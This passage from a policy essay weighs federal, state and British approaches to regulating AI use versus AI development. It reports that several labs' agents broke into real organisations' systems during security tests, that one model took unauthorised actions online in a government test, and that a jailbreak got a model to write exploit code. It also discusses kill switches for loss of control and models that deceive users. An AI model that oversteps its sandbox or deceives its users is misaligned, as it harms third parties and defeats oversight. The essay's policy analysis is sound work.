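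Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that the draft turns the present floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". California can now add to SB 53 whenever it learns something new, but under the draft it would have to wait three years or persuade Congress. Bullock supports most of the federal framework but reaches the same conclusion about the draft as written, mainly because of the laws it would stop states from passing between 2027 and 2029.

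The suspension is temporary, which is some reassurance, but Congress has extended such measures before. In 1998 it barred states for three years from introducing new taxes on internet access, then renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

ARI worries about software that screens job applicants or holds down wages. It argues that the evidence of bias is often in training records that only the developer has, and that a state that cannot regulate training could do little except forbid employers to use AI. But a state could instead require any hiring tool that employers use to have passed a bias test. That would regulate use, and an employer whose tool failed could buy another. Ordinary discrimination law would also remain in force, and a court hearing a claim could order the developer to produce its records. ARI's argument is stronger for laws that require developers to disclose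 such records before anyone sues. Trahan's office itself says the draft would displace California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

Safety groups disagree with industry about the audits. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the checking at first, because a market of private auditors does not exist yet. NetChoice, a technology trade group, supports the effort in general but told Roll Call that the audit regime was "aggressive" and could put trade secrets at risk. Bullock quotes the House Democrats' AI commission as saying that the whole draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", and replies that hardly any other bill in Congress attempts as much.

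### The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

By September 2026 members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). One of them, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), came from the draft. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill built from the draft's provisions on audits and transparency reports. It leaves the sections on schools and jobs for later, which should make it easier to pass. But the dispute over state regulation remains, since the sponsors' summary says that uniform national standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

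The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the same day, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down in an emergency. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026).

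The bill followed OpenAI's announcement that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the power would apply in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. That plainly covers an agent that breaks out of a test, and it might also cover Fable 5, since Anthropic did not intend the model to write exploit code for someone who had found a jailbreak. If so, the government could cite the statute the next time it wanted to withdraw a model, instead of relying on an awkward reading of export law.

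Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that such proposals leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what the order shuts off and when it is justified. What the order shuts off matters most to customers. An order against one misbehaving agent need not affect the travel firm, but an order against the model behind that agent would also switch off the firm's booking assistant. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

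Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would put advanced models through a federal testing programme before release. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangers that break no law. The Future of Privacy Forum lists five federal chatbot bills, including the GUARD Act.

None of these bills appears to have become law. Any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the Congress elected on 3 November 2026 takes over, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. The New York and Illinois frontier laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

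## The case for regulating use

The Great American AI Act would leave the regulation of use to the states and bring development under federal rules. Some supporters of use-based regulation would go further and leave development largely unregulated. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues that legislators who want to protect consumers should pass laws against harming them, whatever technology the offender used. Perault wrote this for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups and led a $150 million investment in Character.AI in 2023.

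John deVadoss, a software executive, made a similar case in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in February 2026. Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, is less opposed to regulating developers. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he accepts that rules on use are workable and argues that no government can stop someone, somewhere, from building capable models.

### Hammers, cars and medicines

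Perault argues that the law has traditionally regulated conduct rather than tools. If someone attacks a neighbour with a hammer, the state prosecutes the attacker and does not regulate how companies make hammers. Congress likewise put no burdens on TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet, and held websites and users responsible for what they did with it.

But governments regulate many tools. American carmakers must meet federal safety standards, no matter how carefully their customers drive. An aircraft maker needs approval for a new design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and a drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. In all these industries, a hidden fault can kill people who had no way of detecting it.

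Whether a frontier model is more like a hammer or an aircraft depends on what it can do. A model that drafts letters needs little supervision, but one that can break into a hospital's computers can do harm that a hammer can't. TCP/IP is a poor comparison for a hosted model like ChatGPT, because no company runs TCP/IP the way OpenAI runs ChatGPT.

Drug law supports Perault's side at least as well as it supports licensing models. American regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, based on evidence from patients who have them. The equivalent for AI would be testing a product for a specific job, since nobody could run such a trial for everything people do with a chatbot.

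### The burden on small companies

Perault also says that startups cannot afford the lawyers and engineers that complicated rules on development require. If only a few large companies can build models, consumers will have less choice.

This is a real risk, but a revenue threshold like the one in the state frontier laws mostly removes it. Perault was writing in January 2025, before any of those laws existed.

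Rules on use can be harder on small organisations. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares two sets of rules on automated decisions that start on 1 January 2027. California's apply only to businesses that meet one of three tests, such as annual revenue above roughly $28 million. Colorado's have no size threshold and also cover nonprofits. A three-person letting agency in Denver could therefore owe a penalty for misusing a tenant-scoring tool, while a frontier developer below the frontier laws' revenue threshold would owe none under those laws.

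### Copies and foreign rivals

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies. DeVadoss and Koonin think this makes development hard to control. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, makes a related complaint about American policy, using as an example Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. That month, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. If an American rule kept a dangerous model off the market, people might be able to download an equally capable one within a year.

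A delay of several months can still help, because it gives hospitals and banks time to fix their software. Easy copying is also a good reason to test a model before its developer publishes the weights, since there is little anyone can do afterwards. Easy copying weakens rules on use too, because a fraudster who runs a downloaded model at home will ignore them. Khawam (2026) thinks that export controls can still work at the right choke points (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

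Companies on both sides have money at stake. SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026) reports that more than 25 companies signed a letter in July urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. The signers included Andreessen Horowitz; Meta, which publishes such models; and Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if open ones became less attractive. It says it opposes a ban, but Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses it of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) notes that the federal government's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models.

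Koonin adds that no country could verify whether its rivals were obeying a treaty on AI development. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and uranium, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather. Koonin's example is a 70-billion-parameter model trained on rented computers.

That example is well below the frontier. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the usual estimate gives:

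6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about a sixteenth of the American states' threshold and also below the EU's. Training a much larger model takes a huge number of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide. But Koonin is still right that an outsider who finds the building cannot see what its computers are doing.

A government can at least inspect companies in its own territory. Koonin would use this power to make frontier developers operating in the United States keep records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and show them to a government body in confidence. Koonin rejects compulsory approval before release, but these requirements still regulate development. A government can also set conditions for foreign developers that want to sell in its market, as the EU and China do, but these conditions don't affect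 a model that a foreign army uses in its own country.

### Free speech and model weights

In the United States, a ban on publishing weights might also violate the First Amendment, as deVadoss warns. The argument goes back to the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged export rules that restricted publication of his encryption program. A federal appeals court treated his source code as protected speech, but later withdrew the opinion. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* reports that two other appeals courts have held that code can be protected, but that such cases are few. If weights are speech too, requiring a licence to publish them would be a prior restraint (a government barrier to speech before it takes place), which courts hardly ever allow.

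Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, whereas weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads. One article in Lawfare therefore argues that weights work only as instructions to a machine and do not deserve the same free-speech protection as source code. Another Lawfare article argues that language models have a clear claim to be treated as pure speech, though it accepts that the state can regulate AI systems. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the free-speech objection to SB 1047 "quite weak", although its authors disagree about whether the bill was good policy.

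Predictions about the Supreme Court also differ. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, believes the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow way to regulate open-weight models. *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that free-speech law is unlikely to stop burdensome AI rules, because almost every justice has questioned whether using AI tools counts as protected speech.

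Even if weights are speech, that is mainly a problem for limits on publishing them. A duty to test an unreleased model or protect it from thieves does not stop anyone from speaking. The state frontier laws require developers to publish documents, and courts can strike down a law that forces a company to speak. The Institute for Law & AI explains that few such laws survive the strictest test courts use. But rules on use also force companies to speak, for instance by requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine. Courts are usually more lenient about plain factual notices in commerce, whether they concern a model or its use.

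Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. These could follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to prove their case promptly before a judge. A licensing system for weights that held regulators to the same requirements would be much fairer than the unexplained letter that Commerce sent to Anthropic.

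### Harm that depends on context

The best argument for regulating use is that a model's effects depend on who uses it and for what. Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, points out that regulators cannot foresee every task, tool and setting, including tools that do not exist when they test the model. A model might explain leases well but discriminate when a landlord asks it to rank tenants. A tester who did not know the landlord's plans would have little reason to check for that.

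Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist, wants independent assessors to keep checking how AI systems behave in the real world. He might profit from this, since he co-founded Arena, a company that evaluates models. But repeated checks are sensible because hosted models change often.

However, some dangerous abilities depend much less on context. A tester doesn't need to know who will use a model to find out whether it can write working code for breaking into computers. Stoica's comparison with people, whom the state does not imprison for being capable of crime, also has limits. The state checks surgeons and pilots before they start work. And a surgeon can treat only one patient at a time, whereas a provider can run the same faulty model in a million conversations at once. Stoica accepts testing before release as a baseline, so the disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give it.

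### DeVadoss's levels of risk

DeVadoss would match a company's duties to the risk of each use. The table summarises the scheme.

| Use | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| General consumer chat | Open-ended conversation, creative writing | Disclose that it is AI, publish a usage policy, let users flag bad answers, stop the chat from drifting into riskier uses |
| Low-risk assistance | Drafting and summarising | Simple disclosure, basic care with data |
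| Decisions about individuals | Screening job applicants | Written risk assessment, human oversight, a record of the model and its tests |
| Safety-critical work | Clinical advice, running a power grid | Tests for that use before launch, monitoring, incident reports and sometimes official authorisation |
| Hazardous functions | Faking a voice to defeat a security check | Licensed facilities and verified operators only; a ban if the main purpose is unlawful |

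Regulating use spares a company that summarises meetings the paperwork required of a hospital supplier. It also gives a company that makes a hiring tool the same duties whether it rents a frontier model or trains a small one.

DeVadoss's scheme is weakest on general chat, which carries light duties even though it can turn into almost any other use, as Adam Raine's parents say his schoolwork chats did. The scheme would require the provider to prevent such shifts, but doing so reliably is hard.

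The strictest level also depends on knowledge of the model, because a company cannot restrict a hazardous function to verified operators until it knows that its model can perform it. For an ability like hacking, the company has to test the model itself, probably before anyone has chosen a use for it.

### Colorado's AI Act

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home, but the law has not yet applied to any such decision. Governor Jared Polis signed it that May despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and attempts to amend it failed in 2025. The legislature postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*.

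Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's AI Act, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it. The Trump administration was still attacking the old law in July, after its repeal, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

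The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the state's AI Act, is weaker than the original. It drops a duty of reasonable care and yearly impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The bill relies mainly on telling people about a decision and letting them contest it.

Suppose the letting agency in Denver uses software that scores applicants for a flat. It must tell them so, although a prominent notice near the application form is enough. If it rejects a woman because of her score, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. She can then ask for the name of the product and the kinds of data it used, and have factual mistakes corrected. If the data wrongly included an eviction, for example, she could also ask for a review by someone with the power to reverse the decision,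 but only as far as this is "commercially reasonable".

These rights would have helped with the evidence problem that the Ada Lovelace Institute's lawyers found in Britain. They would help her less if a biased tool had used accurate data, because she cannot demand a correction to the score itself. Colorado's discrimination law still applies, and the new Act divides fault between the software's developer and the agency. It also voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. A developer must tell its business customers about updates likely to affect results, which would give the agency a chance to test the new version.

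These requirements may not apply to general chatbots. The Act exempts a chatbot that answers consumers' questions if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them, as OpenAI's terms do for housing decisions. If the agency pasted applications into ChatGPT and asked which tenant to choose, it might claim the exemption. The attorney general could reply that the agency itself intended to use ChatGPT for the decision, and that its staff were not the consumers the exemption refers to. That seems the better reading, but the wording is open to dispute. The Act also exempts most decisions by health-care providers, except those about employment.

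Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, and until 2030 a company normally gets 60 days to correct a mistake if the attorney general thinks it can be corrected. For the first budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee.

Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, quotes the department's plan to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wants at least 12 months between the final rules and any duty to follow them, because a promise of leniency does not bind the attorney general. The complaint is reasonable, since companies may see the rules only weeks before they take effect. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for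 stronger rules at the same stage.

Colorado's experience undermines the idea that rules on use are politically easier. California signed its frontier law 16 months after Colorado signed its original Act, yet California's law is already in force. One likely reason is that a frontier law burdens a few developers, while Colorado's Act affects employers, lenders, landlords and schools across the state, who can all lobby against it.

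Narrower rules on use do better. In 2026 Colorado also passed laws on chatbots used by minors, health insurers' use of AI to review treatment, and AI in psychotherapy (Vivek, 2026, *Summary of Legislation*). But Governor Polis vetoed a bill against using personal surveillance data to set prices and wages.

Nobody yet knows whether Colorado's Act works. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many companies the department sued and how many it gave time to correct mistakes. Those figures will measure enforcement, not whether qualified tenants are more likely to get a flat.

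### Utah's acne pilot

Utah has regulated one use of AI by permitting it under conditions. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health can issue initial prescriptions for acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

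This is close to what Stoica and deVadoss recommend. The state judges the AI on the job it will do, and the company earns more freedom as evidence accumulates. Acne is also a sensible place to start because most mistakes would cause irritated skin or wasted money. Some acne creams, however, are unsuitable during pregnancy.

The first stages can catch common mistakes but may miss rare ones. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, and the physician recognises every mistake, the chance of seeing at least one among the first 100 patients is:

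1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If an AI service makes a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance that at least one such mistake has occurred is about 10% after 100 patients and 39% after 500. A clean record after 500 patients would therefore be fairly weak evidence about rare mistakes. Evidence that weak may be acceptable for a skin cream, but not for a drug that could stop someone's heart.

The state could also learn less from the results if Nolla later changed the underlying model. A cautious regulator would then go back to requiring a physician to approve every prescription, at least for a while.

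Utah's pilot probably met less resistance than Colorado's Act because it gives a company permission to do something it wants to do. The same approach would not help with a landlord's scoring tool, which needs no permission. After two months, the pilot is too new to show whether its patients do as well as those who see a doctor. To find out, the state would need to compare outcomes for similar patients in both groups, including how many had side effects and how many later needed a different treatment.

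## The case for regulating models and companies

Rules on use work best when the business using the AI can fix the problem. The travel firm can correct its assistant's refund rules, and the letting agency in Denver can stop using a biased score, but neither can repair a fault in the model itself. People who want to regulate developers usually begin their case with such faults.

### One developer or thousands of deployers

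In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, an essay that followed the withdrawal of Fable 5, Ritchie argues that Britain needs a regulator for the most powerful models. Ritchie, a Labour supporter who co-wrote a book chapter on British AI regulation, wants the government to keep its 2024 manifesto promise of binding rules for the few companies that develop these models.

Ritchie says that if the government wants chatbots to resist jailbreaks, it can ask the developers once or ask intermediaries thousands of times. Suppose 3,000 British businesses rent the same model, and a simple trick makes it start sexual conversations with children. Each business could add its own filter, but even if 99% did so properly, 30 would still be offering an unsafe chatbot. The developer could retrain the model, or filter its answers, for all 3,000 at once. The developer is therefore the least-cost avoider,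 as the travel firm was for the refund rule.

Fixing a fault in a model can make the model worse for everyone who uses it. Anthropic's fix for the Fable 5 jailbreak, for example, also disrupted ordinary coding work. And a developer cannot correct mistakes that depend on one deployer's data. As a rough test, if the same fault turns up in the products of many unrelated businesses, the developer should probably have to deal with it. For other faults, Ritchie would keep rules on use.

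Ritchie's proposed regulator would make testing before release compulsory, whereas the AI Security Institute needs developers' consent to test and cannot make them act on what it finds. Some people fear that companies might stop cooperating with the Institute if a regulator could use its findings against them. Ritchie would therefore keep the two bodies separate, with strict limits on what they share. The Institute already keeps companies' confidential information from the CMA and Ofcom.

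The drawback of that separation is that if the Institute learned that a model could help someone make a weapon, it could not tell the regulator, which would have to find out independently. An exception for serious danger would be sensible, though it would weaken the promise of confidentiality. But companies may stop cooperating anyway. Ritchie points out that a company that learns of a new risk from the Institute might face a negligence claim if it does nothing, which gives it a reason not to ask.

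Britain's other difficulty is that most of the developers are American or Chinese, so its strongest sanction would be to keep a model out of the country. Critics reply that a virus made with an American model would still spread to Britain, which would have given up a model that might help find a cure. Ritchie sees some merit in this but doubts that access would help much, since it is easier to make a dangerous virus than to stop one. A ban would work much better against a chatbot that talks to children about sex, because most of the harm to people in Britain would come from using it there.

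### Harm before there is a customer

Some harm involves no deployer. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests, as OpenAI's had at Hugging Face. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in a closed environment, but a set-up mistake had left them connected to the internet. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, notes that the incidents at the first three companies to admit them all arose in internal evaluations, not in products customers were using.

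The public learned about these incidents slowly. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, from January. Meta and Google confirmed theirs only after press reports. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's three incidents dated from May and that the outside testing company, Irregular, said it had told the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents publicly on 18 September.

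Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the AI Security Institute on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a government test. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test.

The hacking laws that a supporter of use-based regulation could cite may not apply here. Hacking offences usually require someone to act deliberately, and nobody at these companies appears to have intended a break-in. The organisations affected could sue for negligence, but a court would first have to decide what a careful AI tester does. A legislature could settle that by requiring developers to isolate their test environments, monitor the models and promptly tell anyone harmed. Those are rules on development, and it is hard to think of a rule on customers' use that would have the same effect.

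The incidents also suggest that compulsory testing is not enough. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed that its models would behave so recklessly, and the damage occurred during testing. A law that required more tests without specifying how to contain them could cause more break-ins.

California's SB 53 did not help much, since the state said that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face fell short of the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company may have wanted its competitors to face the same scrutiny, but it will now find it harder to argue that a stricter law would be unbearable.

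### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also use a model for its own work without ever selling it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examine how four sets of rules treat such internal use. They cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code, and OpenAI's goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Developers often use internal versions that refuse no requests. Such a model may also be able to change the company's software or start training its successor, which no customer's chatbot can do.

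Kwon and Casper find three gaps. The first concerns scope. Suppose a few engineers try out a model as a coding assistant, and six months later half the company depends on it. The experiment has become a deployment without a release, and the law may not identify when that happened. California and New York require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally", but neither state defines "extensively".

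The second gap is that companies assess a model at fixed points while the model keeps changing. A developer might promise to reassess its model after any update that raises its score on a hacking test by at least 10%. Ten updates that each raised the score by 5% would never trigger a reassessment, but together they would raise it by:

1.05^10 − 1 ≈ 63%

A regulator could close this loophole by measuring change since the last assessment rather than since the last update. The second 5% update would then take the total past 10%. Kwon and Casper's wider complaint is harder to address, because under all the rules now in force the developer largely decides which changes matter.

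The third gap is in information. When a company sells a model, customers, researchers and journalists notice its faults. These groups don't see an internal model, so a regulator may have the power to demand documents without knowing there is anything to ask for. The table summarises how the three gaps appear in the rules that Kwon and Casper studied.

| Rules | Internal use | Changes to the model | What officials see |
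|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably covered once the model is part of a working system; no court has tested this | Developer judges whether a change is material | Mainly a general safety framework and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | Covered, with "extensive" use undefined | Developer sets the criteria; quarterly risk summaries | Summaries without the test data |
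| New York's RAISE Act | Same | Same | Same, plus a register of developers |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill) | No effective enforcement until release | Assessment centres on release | Code, data and weights, if officials know whom to ask |

The EU entry depends on a generous reading of the Act. Kwon and Casper rely on a passage in its preamble, under which a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. This passage might cover a coding assistant that staff use in Paris, but it would be less useful for a model that a company runs only in San Francisco, or for one that escapes from a test before anyone has put it into service.

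Developers reasonably object that research would suffer if every experiment needed paperwork, and that a regulator holding details of unreleased models would attract spies. Kwon and Casper accept both concerns. On secrecy, they note that US regulators keep inspectors inside nuclear plants and see drug companies' trial plans before any drug is sold, so officials can handle valuable information if they have funding for secure facilities and expert staff.

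A law on experiments could apply once the company relies on a model for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This targets the risk well, but officials would depend on the company's own description of how it uses the model. The law could instead apply once the computing power used to run the model passes a set total. This is easier to verify, but it would also cover a harmless model that summarises a great many emails. A legislature could combine the two, using the total to decide who must report and the model's work to decide what further duties apply.

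Kwon and Casper suggest that comparable internal and external systems should face the same safety and security requirements. That goes slightly too far. A public chatbot should refuse to explain how to make nerve gas, but a safety researcher trying to find out what the model knows may need a version that doesn't refuse. Equal protection against theft is easier to justify, since a thief would probably prefer the unrestricted version.

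### Regulating the company

A law could avoid the difficulty of separating research from deployment by regulating the developer as a whole. The sample text that Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted in 2025 would define a "covered frontier developer" as a company that spent more than $1 billion on research into broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or planned to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and say that a legislature could count spending on computing power instead.

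The table applies three tests to three invented companies: that trigger, a trigger based on training computation, and the combined test for full duties under the state frontier laws.

| Company | Model trained with over 10^26 operations | State laws: such a model and revenue above $500 million | Research spending above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with no revenue that spends $1.4 billion on research and trains one huge model | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
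| Established developer that spends $2 billion and builds its products from many smaller models | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Small laboratory that spends $50 million and distils a very capable model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Ball and Ramakrishnan mostly leave open what covered companies would have to do. A mild law would require a company to disclose how it trains and tests its models and how it guards against sabotage by staff. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest option they mention, but do not recommend, is supervision like that of nuclear power plants, with licences and constant inspection.

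One of their examples would help with the second gap that Kwon and Casper identified. The company would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any model it was training, storing or deploying, and would report big decisions in between. Nobody would have to decide whether an update had created a "new" model. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) says that question has already caused confusion under the EU's AI Act. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and Anthropic did not find its January incident until August.

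Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on models miss some risks. For example, a developer might have a highly capable agent without secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model with it. Each might pass its own safety test, but the two could be dangerous together. Thresholds based on training computation also raise measurement questions, such as whether to count failed training runs or the computation used to create artificial training data, and two states with identically worded rules could answer them differently.

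They see a different weakness in rules on use. A model may learn during training to deceive people, and its users will generally be unable to detect this. It would be pointless for a law to hold users responsible for a model that was defrauding them.

They add that rules on use can be very burdensome, and cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill. The bill defined a "decision" so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. This criticism of the bill is fair, but it hardly applies to narrow rules like Utah's for acne prescriptions.

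The comparison with other industries is more persuasive. Governments supervise banks as companies partly because a bank's products can become risky overnight if its controls fail, whereas a pill that has left the factory does not become more dangerous if its manufacturer's management deteriorates. A hosted model is more like a bank's product, since the developer keeps running it and can change it at any time.

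A developer might try to stay below the spending trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that such a split would be obvious among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. They have no comparable answer for the small laboratory in the table. If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, they write, entity-based regulation will still be necessary but may not be adequate. They would then want heavy investment in protecting infrastructure, and they admit they have no very good answer for how to regulate everyone else.

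### Ageing thresholds, weak regulators and capture

Spending thresholds can go out of date too. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months of the bill's veto, DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and failed attempts, so it doesn't measure the company's annual spending. But a $1 billion trigger could still miss important developers if AI makes research itself much cheaper, or cover companies well behind the frontier if spending keeps rising.

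Winter and Bullock would let an agency define frontier models and revise the definition regularly. This would be quicker than passing a new statute, but voters have less control over an agency than over a legislature, and startups would be less certain that a rule for very large companies won't later apply to them. A legislature could limit the agency's discretion, for example by setting a minimum company size that only a new statute could lower.

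An agency also needs people who understand the technology. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build this expertise now and mostly hold off on stricter rules until the need is clear. They favour reporting duties, whistleblower protections and independent audits, and reject a system that would license only models already proved safe. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years, so a government that waits for a crisis may overreact or regulate incompetently. The order against Fable 5, issued two months after their essay, looks like an example of what they feared.

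Their proposals would put little burden on developers. They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. But such a rule, like the state frontier laws, would not stop a dangerous release. Their argument for patience has also weakened since April, because the break-ins gave governments a specific problem to regulate, and better isolation of tests is a fairly obvious first remedy.

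Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own precautions and officials check them. They think the state still needs stronger independent assessment and more information about serious incidents, because without these it would mostly have to take companies at their word.

Expertise brings a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. A regulator of five to ten firms would deal constantly with the same few executives, and its staff might hope to work for them. The notes on contributors in Ziosi and colleagues' report show how closely connected the field is. Dean Ball, Ramakrishnan's co-author and an adviser on the report, now works at OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, is now at Anthropic. Another writer, Michael Chen, has joined the California office that receives incident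 reports.

These moves suggest that companies can outbid governments for many of the people who know how to check them. They don't show that anyone's work was biased, and the state probably gained from hiring Chen. It would help if governments paid competitive salaries, made officials wait before joining a company they had supervised, and published their decisions, as the EU's AI Office must.

Large firms could also use the rules to keep out competitors, though a high spending threshold makes this less likely. The greater risk may be that the biggest companies persuade officials to accept those firms' current practices as the standard, and then face no pressure to improve.

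### Whether voluntary promises can replace law

Developers have made many safety promises without a statute requiring them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to assess their models' risks and to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

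Companies' voluntary promises have had some effect, since the safety frameworks that state laws now require began as voluntary documents. But a promise covers only the risks the company anticipated. A California State Senate press release supporting SB 53 cited voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models and adopt robust security protocols. Models from all four companies later broke into other organisations' systems during testing.

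A company can also withdraw a promise. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitments to pause development even if its competitors did not. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety criticised that decision in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). There is a serious argument for the change, since a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the same argument applies to any promise that puts a company at a disadvantage to rivals that have not made it, so voluntary commitments are least reliable when that disadvantage is greatest.

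Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has drawn a similar conclusion. He said that if it matters so much when a single company changes its self-regulation, "that is a giant flashing sign that it should be a regulated thing" (quoted by Ritchie).

Nine months after dropping the commitments, Anthropic delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said that no incident had prompted it. The delay shows that a company may make a real sacrifice without a legal order, which counts against the view that developers respond only to force.

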